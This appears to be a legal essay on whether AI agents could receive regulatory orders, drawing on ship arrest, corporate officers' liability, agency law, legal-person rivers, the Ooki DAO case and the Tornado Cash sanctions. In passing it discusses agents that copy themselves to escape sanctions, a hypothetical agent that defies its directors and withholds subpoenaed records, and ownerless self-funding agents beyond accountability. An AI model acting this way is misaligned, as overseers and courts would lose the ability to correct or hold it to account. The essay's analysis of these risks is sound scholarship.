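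The inspector gives the master a report that lists the defects and tells him that the ship may not sail until they are fixed. The authority also informs the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The master reports to the company that manages the ship, and the company orders a new pump and sends a technician. The inspector comes back, watches the crew run the pump and lower the lifeboat, and lifts the detention. If the port has no suitable repair yard, the authority can let the ship sail to one elsewhere under conditions. Under the EU's 2009 directive on port state control, the company has to pay the costs of the detention. The owner or operator can appeal, but the ship stays detained during the appeal.

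The inspector issues all three kinds of regulatory order by requesting information, requiring repairs and forbidding the ship to sail. The ship is the target of these orders, and people say that the inspector "detained the ship", but the master and the company must act on them, and the crew and the technician carry out the work.

The ship's physical qualities make the inspector's job much easier. A permanent identification number on its hull distinguishes it from sister ships. It always has a master, whom the inspector can find on board. It can't leave without tugs, a pilot or at least an open harbour. An authority could try something similar with AI agents by having a hosting company suspend a faulty agent until the operator has repaired it.

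Detaining a ship does not get it repaired, though. Owners sometimes abandon an old ship when the repairs would cost more than it is worth, leaving the port with a rusting hull and often an unpaid crew. The authority can keep the ship from sailing, but it no longer has anyone it can usefully order to make the repairs. With an AI agent that has no owner, regulators would face this problem from the start.

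### An agent without an owner

Leibo and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later it causes some damage, and the victims cannot find a responsible person. The agent may consist of open-source code from contributors all over the world, so that there is no obvious developer to blame either.

Leibo and colleagues note that shipowners, too, were often distant or hidden behind companies, so maritime law personified the ship. They propose personifying the AI agent in the same way, so that a court could give judgment against it, seize its operating capital, or "arrest" its core software. They consider it simpler to require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, but they expect this to fail in the cases that worry them, because sponsors can also die or disappear.

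Their test is usefulness, so someone who sides with the House of Lords in the dispute over personification could still accept their argument. The more serious problem is that arrest works because of certain features of ships, and agents differ from ships in most of the relevant ways.

A ship is a single object, so when the court condemned the Malek Adhel, Nunez could not carry on in a copy of it. An agent may be running in forty places, and a court that seizes one copy leaves the rest running. It is also unclear which copies a lien would follow. If an agent causes a loss on Monday and someone copies it on Tuesday, the copy has the same code and the same memories of Monday, but it did not exist when the loss occurred. Leibo and colleagues warn of agents that copy themselves to escape a sanction, and want institutions to make this harder, for example by recording which agent created which.

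A ship is also in one place at a time, so a warrant valid only within one district works well against a ship at a pier. But an agent's model may be running in Oregon while its records are in Ireland and its payments go through Singapore, and the agent can move to another data centre before a lawyer can draft a complaint.

Arresting an AI agent may also secure little money, because code that anyone can download for free has hardly any sale value. A self-funding agent's assets are mostly its cash, customers and credentials. Suppose it has $40,000 in an account and causes a loss of $2 million. If a court set security by the formula in Rule E, and the appraiser valued the software at nothing, the ceiling would be $40,000, or 2% of the claim. The victims of a collision can also face a shortfall, but a seagoing ship is nearly always worth something, if only as scrap.

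The comparison with ships seems weakest when an agent has no owner, because arrest normally depends on someone wanting the ship back. A shipowner hires lawyers, contests a weak claim and posts security for a strong one. Without an owner, nobody may appear for the agent at the hearing that due process requires, and a competitor with a weak claim could then shut down a useful service. The court could appoint a lawyer or let the agent argue for itself, but maritime procedure has no model for the latter, since a ship's owners argue its case, as they did for the brig Malek Adhel.

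An AI agent would be easier to maintain under arrest than a ship. An arrested ship needs a berth, fuel and a crew to keep it safe, and it still deteriorates. A court that controlled an agent's only copy could store it at almost no cost, with its memory and logs intact as evidence, and restart it if the claim failed. However, the court would have difficulty confirming that no other copies existed.

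### What a court could seize instead

A claimant might do better to seize the things an agent needs to operate, most obviously its money. Under Rule E, the marshal seizes intangible property by leaving the papers with whoever owes the money or holds the property. That party must then answer to the court unless it pays the amount of the claim. If an agent's earnings are in a bank, the seizure is an instruction addressed to the bank, which can be penalized for ignoring it.

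If only the agent has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the court may have no bank or other third party to instruct, although some companies that issue digital currencies can freeze the units they have issued. The US sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that ran as code that no one could stop, raised this problem acutely.

Leibo and colleagues suggest making sure in advance that there is money to seize. Roman slave owners could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner's liability was limited to the amount in it. A "digital peculium" would be registered capital or insurance that an agent must have before it can operate. The general bond in maritime law is similar. An owner can file one to cover future lawsuits against a ship, and while the bond is at least double the total of the pending claims, the marshal does not arrest the ship. A digital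 peculium would let claimants collect from an agent that has no other assets, up to the fund's limit. But somebody has to require the capital or insurance before the harm occurs, and an agent started anonymously on a rented server is the least likely to have it. Leibo and colleagues would also let courts seize an agent's registered title, which would require a register of agents.

Computing capacity is harder to seize than money. A marshal could remove a server from a data centre, but the same machine may also be running other customers' software, such as a hospital's payroll. It would make more sense to order the hosting company to suspend the agent's account, though that again makes a company the addressee. If a court froze the bank account of an agent that pays for its own hosting, the hosting company would probably switch it off for non-payment within a month or two without being ordered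 to, but any copies that someone else was paying for would keep running.

A domain name may be the closest thing on the internet to a ship. Each name is unique, a registry keeps the official record of it, and some names are worth millions. In 1999 the carmaker Porsche tried to sue 128 domain names in a federal court in Virginia, where the company that ran the registry was based. The court dismissed the case because the trademark statute Porsche relied on did not allow suits against things. Later that year, Congress passed the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act, which allows suits against domain names.

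Under the act, a trademark owner can sue a domain name in the district where the name's registrar or registry is located. The owner must first show either that the court has no jurisdiction over the person behind the name, or that the owner could not find that person after writing to the postal and email addresses on record and publishing any notice the court requires. Once the registrar or registry receives the complaint, it must deposit documents that give the court control of the name, and it may not transfer the name while the case is pending. The court can cancel the name or transfer it to the trademark owner, but it can't award damages. Harrods, the London department store, sued 60 domain names registered by a former subsidiary in Buenos Aires, and in 2002 a federal appeals court upheld the transfer of 54 of them.

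The act's conditions would suit an ownerless agent quite well, since there too the claimant can find no one to sue. But the act covers only trademark violations, and Porsche's first attempt suggests that courts will wait for a statute before they let people sue other things. US authorities can also seize domain names through forfeiture if criminals use them. As with the bank account, the order in practice goes to a company, here the registrar or registry.

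Losing a domain name would affect some agents much more than others. An agent that runs a popular online shop could lose most of its customers overnight, while one that trades with other software through a numerical internet address might not lose any.

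## Corporations: how an order reaches an artificial person

A court that wants to freeze an AI agent's money sends an order to a bank. The bank is an artificial person and can't read the order itself, yet regulators address orders to companies every day, and the companies usually comply. Companies are therefore the most obvious precedent for the view that software could be an addressee too.

### From the envelope to the officers

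Suppose a regulator orders a chemicals distributor, incorporated in Delaware, to hand over its shipping records. US states require every corporation to keep a registered agent, a human or company with a street address in the state that accepts legal papers on its behalf. Many registered agents are firms that do this for thousands of corporations. Once the registered agent has the order, the distributor generally counts as notified, even if the envelope sits in a mail room for a week.

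Someone at a company still has to read an order addressed to it. Delaware's corporation statute requires each company to give its registered agent the name, address and telephone number of a human being who can receive the agent's messages. If a company fails to keep a registered agent, the sender can often deliver the papers to a state official instead. Leibo and colleagues treat registration, designated agents and headquarters as practical ways of giving a company an address even though it has no body, and they want AI agents to have something equivalent.

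At the distributor, the contact passes the order to a lawyer, who tells the warehouse to stop deleting files. A manager exports the records and the lawyer sends them off. Any of these people could refuse or secretly discard a folder.

*Wilson v. United States*, a 1911 U.S. Supreme Court case, arose when Christopher Wilson, president of the United Wireless Telegraph Company, openly refused to hand over its books. A grand jury had indicted him and others in August 1910 over fraudulent use of the mails, and in October the company received a subpoena for the books that held copies of his letters from May and June 1909. Wilson came before the grand jury and confirmed that he had the books with him, but kept them. He argued that the letters might incriminate him and that the subpoena was addressed only to the company. The court ordered him into custody until he stopped obstructing the company's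 compliance.

After a second subpoena, a majority of the directors passed a resolution demanding the books from their president, Wilson. He refused again, and the court again ordered him into custody.

The Supreme Court upheld both orders. Justice Charles Evans Hughes saw no reason to require that a subpoena be addressed to an officer, since people can already sue a company and courts can restrain it by injunction. A command to a company, he wrote, "is in effect a command to those who are officially responsible" for its affairs. If they know of the order and block it, or fail to do what they can to carry it out, the court can punish them for contempt along with the company. Hughes took this from an older case about a municipal board, in which the court had proposed to "operate upon the agents through the corporation".

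Wilson could not withhold the books on the ground that they might incriminate him, because they belonged to the company and a company has no privilege against self-incrimination. The court reasoned that the state creates corporations and gives them special privileges, so it may inspect how they use those privileges. A legislature that made AI agents addressees could presumably deny them the privilege against self-incrimination too. That would help investigators, who will often want an agent's logs.

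### Officers who did not know

An officer must know of an order to be in contempt of it. Some statutes, though, make officers criminally liable for their company's violations even if they were unaware of them. This liability is for breaking a general law, not for disobeying an order, but it shows how far responsibility can extend beyond the company.

Joseph Dotterweich was the general manager of a firm in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the shipments were adulterated or mislabelled. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority accepted that this could be hard on a manager who had meant no harm, but preferred to put the risk on someone who could at least find out about the danger rather than on customers who couldn't.

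In 1975 the court applied the same rule to John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The Food and Drug Administration had written to him about rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Park asked his legal department, which told him the manager in Baltimore was taking care of it. A later inspection found rodents again. Park's conviction stood, though he was fined only $250. An officer in his position could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation.

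These cases suggest that an order to an AI agent would not have to release its operator. Dotterweich was convicted although his company was not, and Wilson was punished over a subpoena addressed only to his company. The law is more generous to shareholders, who normally are not liable for the company's debts. A legislature that made AI agents addressees would have to choose whether to treat operators like these officers or like shareholders.

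The defence of being powerless could become important if companies hand more of their work to AI agents. Suppose United Wireless had kept its letters in an encrypted archive and only an AI agent had the key. The grand jury subpoenas the letters and the directors tell the agent to release them, but it refuses because it has concluded that the president's privacy comes first. The court cannot use the threat of jail to coerce the agent. The directors have done everything in their power, so they are probably not in contempt under Hughes's rule.

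In practice, the regulator could usually turn to someone else. The hosting company might be able to copy the key from the agent's memory, or the developer might be able to alter the agent. If not, the order would fail even though the company had received it, understood it and wanted to obey. The directors could still be held responsible for letting software hold the only key. Under a statute like the one in Park's case, a court would be unlikely to excuse officers who had caused their own powerlessness.

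### Whether "agents" includes software

Under Rule 65(d)(2), a federal injunction against a company also binds the company's "officers, agents, servants, employees, and attorneys", and "other persons" who actively work with any of them, if they have actual notice of it. When the district court told Perplexity to keep its shopping Assistant out of Amazon's store, the order also bound any Perplexity engineer who had heard of it. Could it have bound the Assistant, as one of Perplexity's "agents"?

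The rule's wording weighs against including software. Its heading is "Persons Bound", and the phrase "other persons" makes sense only if everyone earlier in the list is also a person. Including software would have changed little for Amazon, because an injunction against a company already covers what the company does with its programs. It would matter if the company decided to defy the court, because the software would then have to refuse an instruction to break the injunction, as an employee who knows of the injunction must.

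The requirement of notice would also be awkward to apply to software. In the Eleventh Circuit case *ADT LLC v. NorthStar Alarm Services, LLC* (2017), a burglar-alarm company called Vision Security had agreed to an injunction against making false statements about its competitor ADT. NorthStar then bought about 8,000 of Vision's customer accounts and hired some of its sales staff, and Vision's owner became NorthStar's president. When ADT accused NorthStar of using the forbidden sales tactics, the appeals court held that the injunction did not bind NorthStar because the two companies were not closely enough connected and there was no evidence that NorthStar had known about it. The court would not assume that NorthStar knew just because its new president did.

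Suppose that Vision had sold NorthStar an AI sales agent with the text of the injunction in its memory, and that nobody at NorthStar had read the injunction. If the software is legally an agent, a court might attribute its knowledge to NorthStar, as courts often do with a human agent's knowledge. If it is a tool, the stored text is equivalent to an unopened file on a hard drive.

The orthodox view is that an AI agent is a tool. The best-known defender of this view is DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law. In that law, agency is a relationship between two persons, one of whom agrees to act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A computer program is not a person, so it can be neither the agent nor the principal (the one for whom an agent acts). In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott compares it to a typewriter,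 a calculator or a fax machine. A US model statute on electronic transactions uses the term "electronic agent", but its official commentary calls such a program a machine and a tool. DeMott also discusses ships, which have "ships' agents" and can be liable, but a ship doesn't appoint its agents or control the lawyer who defends it.

Adrian McCullagh reaches the same conclusion for British, Australian and American law in an article presented on Legal Theory Blog (*McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026). He argues that "AI agent" is a technological label that is legally inaccurate, because the systems cannot assent to anything, hold property or bear responsibility.

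Kolt calls this the apparent consensus but notes that the Restatement qualifies it with "at present". The Restatement also cites only one article in support and none of the earlier scholarship on the other side. John Fischer argued in the 1990s that if someone uses a computer as they would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. More recently, Matthew Scherer observed that agents in agency law are already expected to be intelligent, to use discretion and sometimes to act against their instructions. This description also fits Claude on a government website. Kolt suggests that the disagreement might be a matter of degree, with the case for applying agency law growing stronger as software becomes more autonomous.

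Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, has an objection to treating software as an agent in law, and it seems decisive for regulators. A principal is generally not liable for what an agent does outside its actual or apparent authority, so operators would have their best excuse when the software had strayed furthest from its authority. The typewriter comparison is crude as a description of a modern AI agent, but it rules this excuse out. DeMott notes that an employer may escape liability when an employee goes off on a "frolic" of his own, but a user has no such defence when a program malfunctions, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction.

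A court can hold the operator responsible without treating an AI agent like a fax machine. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper, whose paper is discussed in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), reject both the "mere tools" view and AI personality, and hold that liability must ultimately attach to natural or legal persons. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law as a list of things that go wrong when people delegate. They would prevent many of these problems through software engineering, for example in the interfaces through which an agent reaches other companies' services, instead of trying to steer software with incentives and penalties made for humans.

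### Idols, endowments and a river

Courts have dealt with other non-human entities besides companies. Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University compares several such entities in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years they have all operated through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace.

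| Entity | Who acts for it |
|---|---|
| Roman *universitas* (a body such as a town or guild) | A representative whom the body appoints |
| Corporation | Directors and officers |
| Hindu idol | The *shebait*, who manages the temple's property |
| Waqf (an Islamic charitable endowment) | The *mutawalli*, its trustee |
| Whanganui River | Two guardians |

The Hindu idol is perhaps the most surprising of these. Indian courts recognise a deity as a legal person that can own land and go to court. In a 1925 case, members of a Calcutta family disputed whether one of them could move the family's idol to his own house. The judges in London, who then heard final appeals from India, thought the idol should have a say in where it was kept, and wanted the lower court to appoint someone with no stake in the dispute to speak for it.

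New Zealand's Whanganui River became a legal person in 2017, after local Māori had pursued their claims to it for more than a century. According to Leibo and colleagues, the law recognises the river as a living whole and an ancestor of the local people, who owe it care in return, but does not treat it as conscious. The statute created an office, Te Pou Tupua, to be the river's "human face". Two people hold it jointly, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the government. They act in the river's name, exercising its rights, performing its duties and taking responsibility for its liabilities.

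The statute made the river the owner of those parts of its bed that had belonged to the state, so it could in principle receive orders as a landowner. Suppose a regional council ordered the river to clear a dangerous pile of logs from its bed. The council would write to the guardians, who would hire a contractor or contest the order. If the guardians ignored the order, the council would know whom to take to court, and the tribes and the government could eventually appoint new guardians. The order would be addressed to the river, but people would carry out every step of compliance.

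This arrangement works less well when the people chosen to act for the legal person don't want the job. Also in 2017, an Indian high court declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and named several public officials as their guardians. The state government appealed, asking among other things whether flood victims could now sue its officials for damage the rivers had caused. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months.

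In Rajagopalan's view, AI agents reverse the older arrangement, in which an entity such as a river has legal status but can do nothing in law without its guardians. An agent has no legal status but can trade, publish and get into other people's computers, sometimes with no identifiable human in the responsible role. The paper sorts agents by who is behind them: a single firm that built and deployed the agent, a separate developer and deployer who are both known, or nobody identifiable. It then tests five kinds of liability, including negligence and product liability, and finds that each fails when nobody is identifiable, because the law has no responsible party to apply it to. Making the agent a legal person would not fix this, because it would supply "a caption without a representative", meaning a name to put on the court papers but nobody to answer them. Rajagopalan instead proposes a system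 of six layers, from registration to suspension, to put a human back in the responsible role.

### How much the precedents prove

This history is enough to answer one objection to naming an AI agent in an order, that an addressee must be human or at least conscious. A telegraph company is neither, and the guardians of the Whanganui River can act for it whether or not people believe it is conscious.

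An order to a company works because it quickly becomes an order to people. They read it, they can go to jail, and the company can replace them. Without such people, the company's legal personhood is of little use to a regulator. A shell company with a rented address and a director who has never heard of its business can validly receive an order. If it fails to respond, the state can dissolve it, but the owner can start another. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) includes this case in its account of "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can usefully trace to an accountable person or institution. A shell company can formally own such an agent and still leave victims without a real defendant.

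The best reply on behalf of AI agents is that companies need people for a reason that does not apply to software. A company can't read an order or act on it without people, so the law had to attach orders to officers. An AI agent could read a regulator's demand for shipping records, find the files and send them itself. It evidently doesn't need guardians to speak for it, as a river does. On this view, non-human entities from Rome to New Zealand have always acted through human officeholders only because none of them could understand an instruction.

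O'Keefe et al. (2025) make the reply more concrete. They want developers to design agents for high-stakes uses, such as government work, to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws and to be loyal to their principals only within those limits. Such an agent might have handed over United Wireless's letters even if Wilson had told it not to.

This deals with part of what officers do. Wilson could read the subpoena and had the books with him, but he was unwilling to hand them over, so the court ordered him into custody. Rajagopalan, quoted on Marginal Revolution, thinks that AI can act intelligently but that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". That may be too strong, since an agent with a goal could take into account the risk of being switched off. Kolt is more cautious and finds it unclear how financial penalties or social disapproval could work against an AI agent. For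 now, a regulator who relied on an agent's obedience would be relying on its training. If the training failed, there would be no second person to put pressure on, unlike when Wilson's directors turned against him.

A company could still have an AI agent read its orders without making the agent the addressee. The chemicals distributor might let an agent open its legal mail, collect the records and draft the reply for a lawyer to check, and the regulator would get its answer sooner. If the agent left out an embarrassing shipment, the order would still bind the distributor, and a lawyer who noticed the gap and let it pass could be punished under the rule in Wilson. An untethered agent might read the order just as well, but if it left out the shipment, the regulator would have no one else to ask about it.

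## The Ooki DAO: an order served through a chat box

An order to a company works largely because the company has officers whom a court can punish. In 2021 two American entrepreneurs, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed their trading business to an organisation with no officers. A year later the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued it and delivered the papers through the help chat on its website.

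### A business with no one in charge

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group of people who run something together through software on a blockchain, a shared ledger that a network of computers maintains. The software sets the rules for making decisions. Members hold digital tokens that give them votes, and they may know each other only by pseudonyms. A DAO typically has no office, board or chief executive. The word "autonomous" is a little misleading, since people still have to make proposals, vote on them and often carry out the decisions.

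Bean and Kistner's company, bZeroX, ran a trading system called the bZx Protocol from June 2019. The system consisted of "smart contracts", programs on the Ethereum blockchain that execute transactions automatically. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings*, the agency's later settlement with the founders, gives the example of a trader who expects ether, Ethereum's currency, to rise against a token worth one dollar. The trader deposits some ether as collateral. A smart contract then borrows dollar tokens from a pool of other users' money, swaps them for more ether and locks it up. The trader's position then gains five times as much as ether does. If ether falls, the contract keeps enough of the collateral to cover the loss.

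The company's website advertised that customers did not have to verify their identity. bZeroX collected about $550,000 in fees, by its own figures. Bean and Kistner held "administrator keys" that let them change the code, pause trading and move the funds in the contracts. In February 2020, after anonymous users allegedly manipulated prices to take money out of the protocol, the company used the keys to halt trading and withdrawals.

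On 23 August 2021 bZeroX transferred the keys to a new DAO. Kistner had explained the plan on a public call, saying that many people in the industry were getting legal notices and that when regulators asked the founders to comply, they would be unable to because "we've given it all to the community". The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) alleged that a key aim was to make the DAO "enforcement-proof".

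Customers could make the same trades as before and paid the same kinds of fees, which now went into the DAO's treasury. To change something, a token holder would raise it in an online forum, test support with a non-binding "snapshot vote", and then call a binding vote on the blockchain. Holders approved a budget this way in September 2021. In December they voted to compensate users who had lost money in a theft, and renamed the organisation Ooki DAO.

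### A settlement and a lawsuit on the same day

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its founders, Bean and Kistner, and sued the DAO. The company and its founders agreed to pay $250,000 without admitting or denying the agency's findings. The founders also had to cooperate with the case against the DAO and stop taking part in its governance, which meant they could no longer vote their tokens.

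The CFTC held the two men liable because they had controlled the company and because they were members of the DAO. It argued that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group that people form without registering it, and that members of such a group are personally liable for its debts if it operates for profit. On this theory, anyone who had voted with Ooki tokens was at risk of personal liability.

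CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented. She wrote that she would have approved a settlement based only on the founders' control of the company. According to the law firm Willkie, she also thought the agency lacked statutory authority for its action.

The lawsuit accused the DAO of offering leveraged trades to the public outside a registered exchange, acting as a futures broker without registering, and having no programme for checking customers' identities. The defendant was the group of people who voted on what to do with the technology. The agency insisted that it was "not suing technology" in a court filing quoted in The National Law Review's *CFTC Ooki DAO Enforcement Action Update*.

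### Notice by chat and forum post

A company would have had a registered agent to receive the lawsuit, but the DAO had no address and had authorised nobody to accept papers. The CFTC therefore sent the summons and complaint through the website's help chat box, posted a notice in the forum, and asked the court to accept this as service. William Orrick, a federal judge in San Francisco, approved the method in a one-page order of 3 October and treated the DAO as served on 22 September (Orrick, 2022).

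Four outside groups asked him to reconsider: LeXpunK (a community of lawyers and software developers), the DeFi Education Fund (an advocacy group), and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. Some argued that a DAO is a technology and that suing one is like trying to hold the internet liable. The DeFi Education Fund also argued that the CFTC had to show its messages were likely to reach the token holders who voted, and had not done so. Several groups thought the agency should have found and served individual holders.

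This last objection had some effect. At a hearing on 7 December, the CFTC told Orrick that Bean and Kistner were token holders. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on DAO* (2022) reports that Orrick had not known this, although the CFTC's September settlement had described both men as members. He ordered the CFTC to serve them, and it did.

Orrick rejected the other objections on 20 December in the *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). He relied heavily on the administrator keys to show that the defendant was more than a technology. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX for using the keys to run the protocol, so it could sue the token holders' organisation for doing the same.

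Under California law, an unincorporated association is a group whose members share a common purpose and act under a common name, where fairness requires the law to recognise the group. The outside groups doubted that people who cast different votes at different times had agreed to anything. Orrick replied that they had joined to govern the DAO, and that losing a vote or abstaining was part of governing it. On fairness, he reasoned that the protocol was allegedly operating in breach of federal law and "someone must be responsible".

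Service must be reasonably calculated to give the defendant actual notice. Token holders prepared their votes in the forum, so a post there would probably reach at least some of them. People had discussed the lawsuit in the forum and on the DAO's Twitter account, and had held a snapshot vote on how to respond. Orrick thought online service was better than a newspaper notice, which courts accept as a last resort even though defendants rarely see it. He called the extra service on the two founders a "belt-and-suspenders" measure, and counted the DAO as served from 20 December instead of September.

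The messages counted as service because people were likely to read them. Orrick did not have to consider whether any program could understand a complaint, so his ruling does not give permission to serve software.

Bean and Kistner, the two members the CFTC could name, were also odd people to serve. Their lawyer accepted the papers for them only as individuals, and their earlier settlement with the CFTC barred them from making proposals or voting, so they could not propose that the DAO obey.

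### Judgment against an absent defendant

The DAO did not respond by the deadline of 10 January 2023, according to CoinGeek. Blockworks quotes Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto asset manager Grayscale, explaining that anyone who defended the DAO in court would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable for what it did.

The CFTC had tried to calm this fear by saying it was not seeking a judgment against any individual member. But it had just held two members personally liable in the settlement, so token holders had good reason to stay away. In March 2023, another federal judge in California let victims of the theft from the protocol proceed with a separate lawsuit on the theory that the token holders were partners.

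Orrick gave judgment for the CFTC on 8 June 2023. In his *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), he held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act because the act's definition includes "associations". The DAO did not appear, so he took the agency's properly pleaded allegations as true, as courts usually do in such cases, which makes the decision a rather weak precedent. The outside groups had argued that token holders' votes did not involve the kind of trading activity the CFTC objected to, and a DAO that defended itself could have presented evidence on this.

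The penalty was $214,514 for each of the three violations, or $643,542 in total. The *Judgment* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently prohibited the DAO from offering the illegal trades, trading on regulated markets and registering with the CFTC. It also required the DAO to take down the webpages it used to offer the trades.

The judgment also applied to any US web host or domain registrar that served the DAO's trading site and had actual notice of the judgment. These companies had to remove the pages within their control, preserve documents and tell the CFTC about other websites the DAO controlled. Orrick thought that shutting down the website might be the only way to give the injunction any effect. Unlike the DAO, the hosts and registrars had addresses, staff and something to lose.

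### The difficulty of enforcement

The CFTC called the result a "sweeping victory" in its introduction to the *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023). Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* was more cautious. Linking tokens to real people is difficult, and the law firm saw the attempt to collect the money as the real test of whether some DAOs are enforcement-proof.

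The treasury was the obvious source of money, but paying from it required a token holder vote. Orrick had noted in December that nobody claimed an individual holder could control these funds. He also found it unclear whether the CFTC could make the holders pay with their own money, a doubt that fits poorly with the agency's theory that members are personally liable.

It was also unsettled who the members were. In its settlement, the CFTC counted people who had voted with their tokens, while Orrick's ruling on service seemed to include anyone who held a token. Under the broader definition, someone who bought $200 worth of tokens as an investment and never voted would be a member. If members are liable for the DAO's debts, that person could owe far more than $200.

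Taking down the website would stop most ordinary customers, who opened positions there with a few clicks. But it would leave the smart contracts in place on at least three blockchains, where people with enough technical skill could still use them or build a new website for everyone else. To pause the contracts, the token holders would have to vote to use their keys, an option that doesn't exist for software that no one controls.

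### Who would have had to obey

The DAO did surprisingly well on the first three tests for an addressee. The statute covered associations, the organisation had a name and a website, and the notice reached people who could vote. It could also have complied, since the holders were able to pause trading and pay the penalty. But no particular person had to start the process of complying. When Christopher Wilson withheld his telegraph company's books, the court could send him to jail. A token holder who ignored the judgment looked like thousands of others, while one who proposed obeying it would have attracted attention as a member, so the personal liability that should have put pressure on members gave them a reason to hide.

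Addressing the order to the DAO did not release the people behind it. The founders had already settled, and the judgment did not decide whether the remaining members were liable. A regulator could similarly name an organisation that uses AI agents without giving up its claims against the operators.

It would be much harder to use the case to name an AI agent itself as a defendant. California's definition of an association requires at least two persons, and a single agent does not count as one. That obstacle would remain even though an agent that runs its own help chat might read and answer a complaint within seconds.

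A DAO whose tokens all belong to AI agents would be a harder case. If each agent votes on behalf of a human or a company, a court could treat those operators as the members and follow Orrick's reasoning. If the agents have no operators, the association has no members that the law recognizes. A court that accepts that someone must be responsible would then have no one to name, though the regulator could still write to the web host.

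## Tornado Cash and the Coreflood botnet: software without and with a stop signal

Ooki's token holders could have paused their trading software but had good reasons not to come forward. In 2020, the developers of Tornado Cash, another service on the Ethereum blockchain, gave up the power to change or stop their main programs. When the US Treasury sanctioned the service two years later, nobody could have carried out an order to switch it off. The authorities did not know who was running Coreflood, malicious software that had infected hundreds of thousands of computers by 2011, but it took commands from a few servers, and a court let the FBI replace those servers.

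### A program without an off switch

A smart contract, like the ones behind Ooki's trades, is a program stored at an address on the blockchain. Anyone can send a transaction to that address, and the network's computers then run the program and record the result. The program can also hold money. For example, a buyer might pay into a smart contract that passes the money to the seller on 1 March unless both cancel the sale. The name is a little misleading, since many smart contracts involve no agreement.

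Code on a blockchain normally stays as its developers published it, including any mistakes. Developers can allow for changes by keeping a key that pauses the program, as Ooki's founders did, or by having it call a second program that they can replace. If they leave out such features or give up the keys, the smart contract is immutable and runs for as long as the blockchain does.

Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a service that hides where digital money came from. Ethereum's records are public, so a company that pays an employee in ether can follow what she does with it. To keep her donations private, she can deposit a fixed amount, say 10 ether, in one of Tornado Cash's pools, alongside other people's deposits of the same size. Weeks later, she can withdraw 10 ether to a new address by giving the smart contract a cryptographic proof that she made one of the deposits. The proof doesn't reveal which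 deposit was hers. Thieves can use the same process to hide where stolen ether came from.

The proofs rely on numbers generated in advance, and anyone who knew all the secrets behind those numbers could have forged withdrawals and emptied the pools. The developers therefore asked volunteers to contribute random data, and more than a thousand did. The pools were safe as long as at least one volunteer kept their contribution secret. According to Midpage's *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), after this "trusted setup ceremony" nobody owned the smart contracts or could change them, not even the developers. The law firm Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) adds that the code needs no maintenance.

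The developers did keep a website, through which most customers used the mixer.

### Sanctions on an address

On 8 August 2022 the U.S. Treasury (2022) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. It said criminals had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The $7 billion appears to be the total that had passed through the mixer, including lawful money.

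The list named the website and, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury sanctions cryptocurrency mixing service Tornado Cash* (2022), 44 associated blockchain addresses. Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022) describes this as the first time the Treasury's sanctions office had listed a "non-entity software protocol". In November 2022 the Treasury replaced the listing with one that treated Tornado Cash as an organisation made up of its founders, developers and DAO.

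The listings prohibited US persons from dealing with Tornado Cash, as Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains, but neither required the software to do anything. The smart contracts were a target, and the list included their addresses so that people would know what to avoid. Circle, which issues the digital currency USD Coin, froze the coins held at listed addresses. GitHub, a code-sharing website, removed the project and suspended its developers' accounts.

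The listing imposed obligations even on people who had done nothing. Soon after it, an anonymous user sent small amounts of ether through the mixer to celebrities, including the talk show host Jimmy Fallon. Nobody can refuse a payment on Ethereum, so the recipients had technically received money from a sanctioned source and were supposed to report it, while the software that sent it had no duties. The Treasury explained that it would not prioritize such cases.

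Deposits to the mixer fell by 68% in the 30 days after the listing, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, but they later recovered. The data company Flipside Crypto counted nearly $2 billion in deposits in the first half of 2024, more than in all of 2023, although the sanctions were still in force. That is roughly $70 million a week, compared with an average of about $45 million a week for the $7 billion the mixer handled in the three years before the listing. These dollar figures also move with the price of ether, but they suggest that the listing's effect depended on people's willingness to obey it, which North Korean hackers had little reason to do.

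### Neither a person nor property

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury and lost in the district court, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour on 26 November 2024. The Treasury had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the government block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. It could therefore block the immutable smart contracts only if they were somebody's property.

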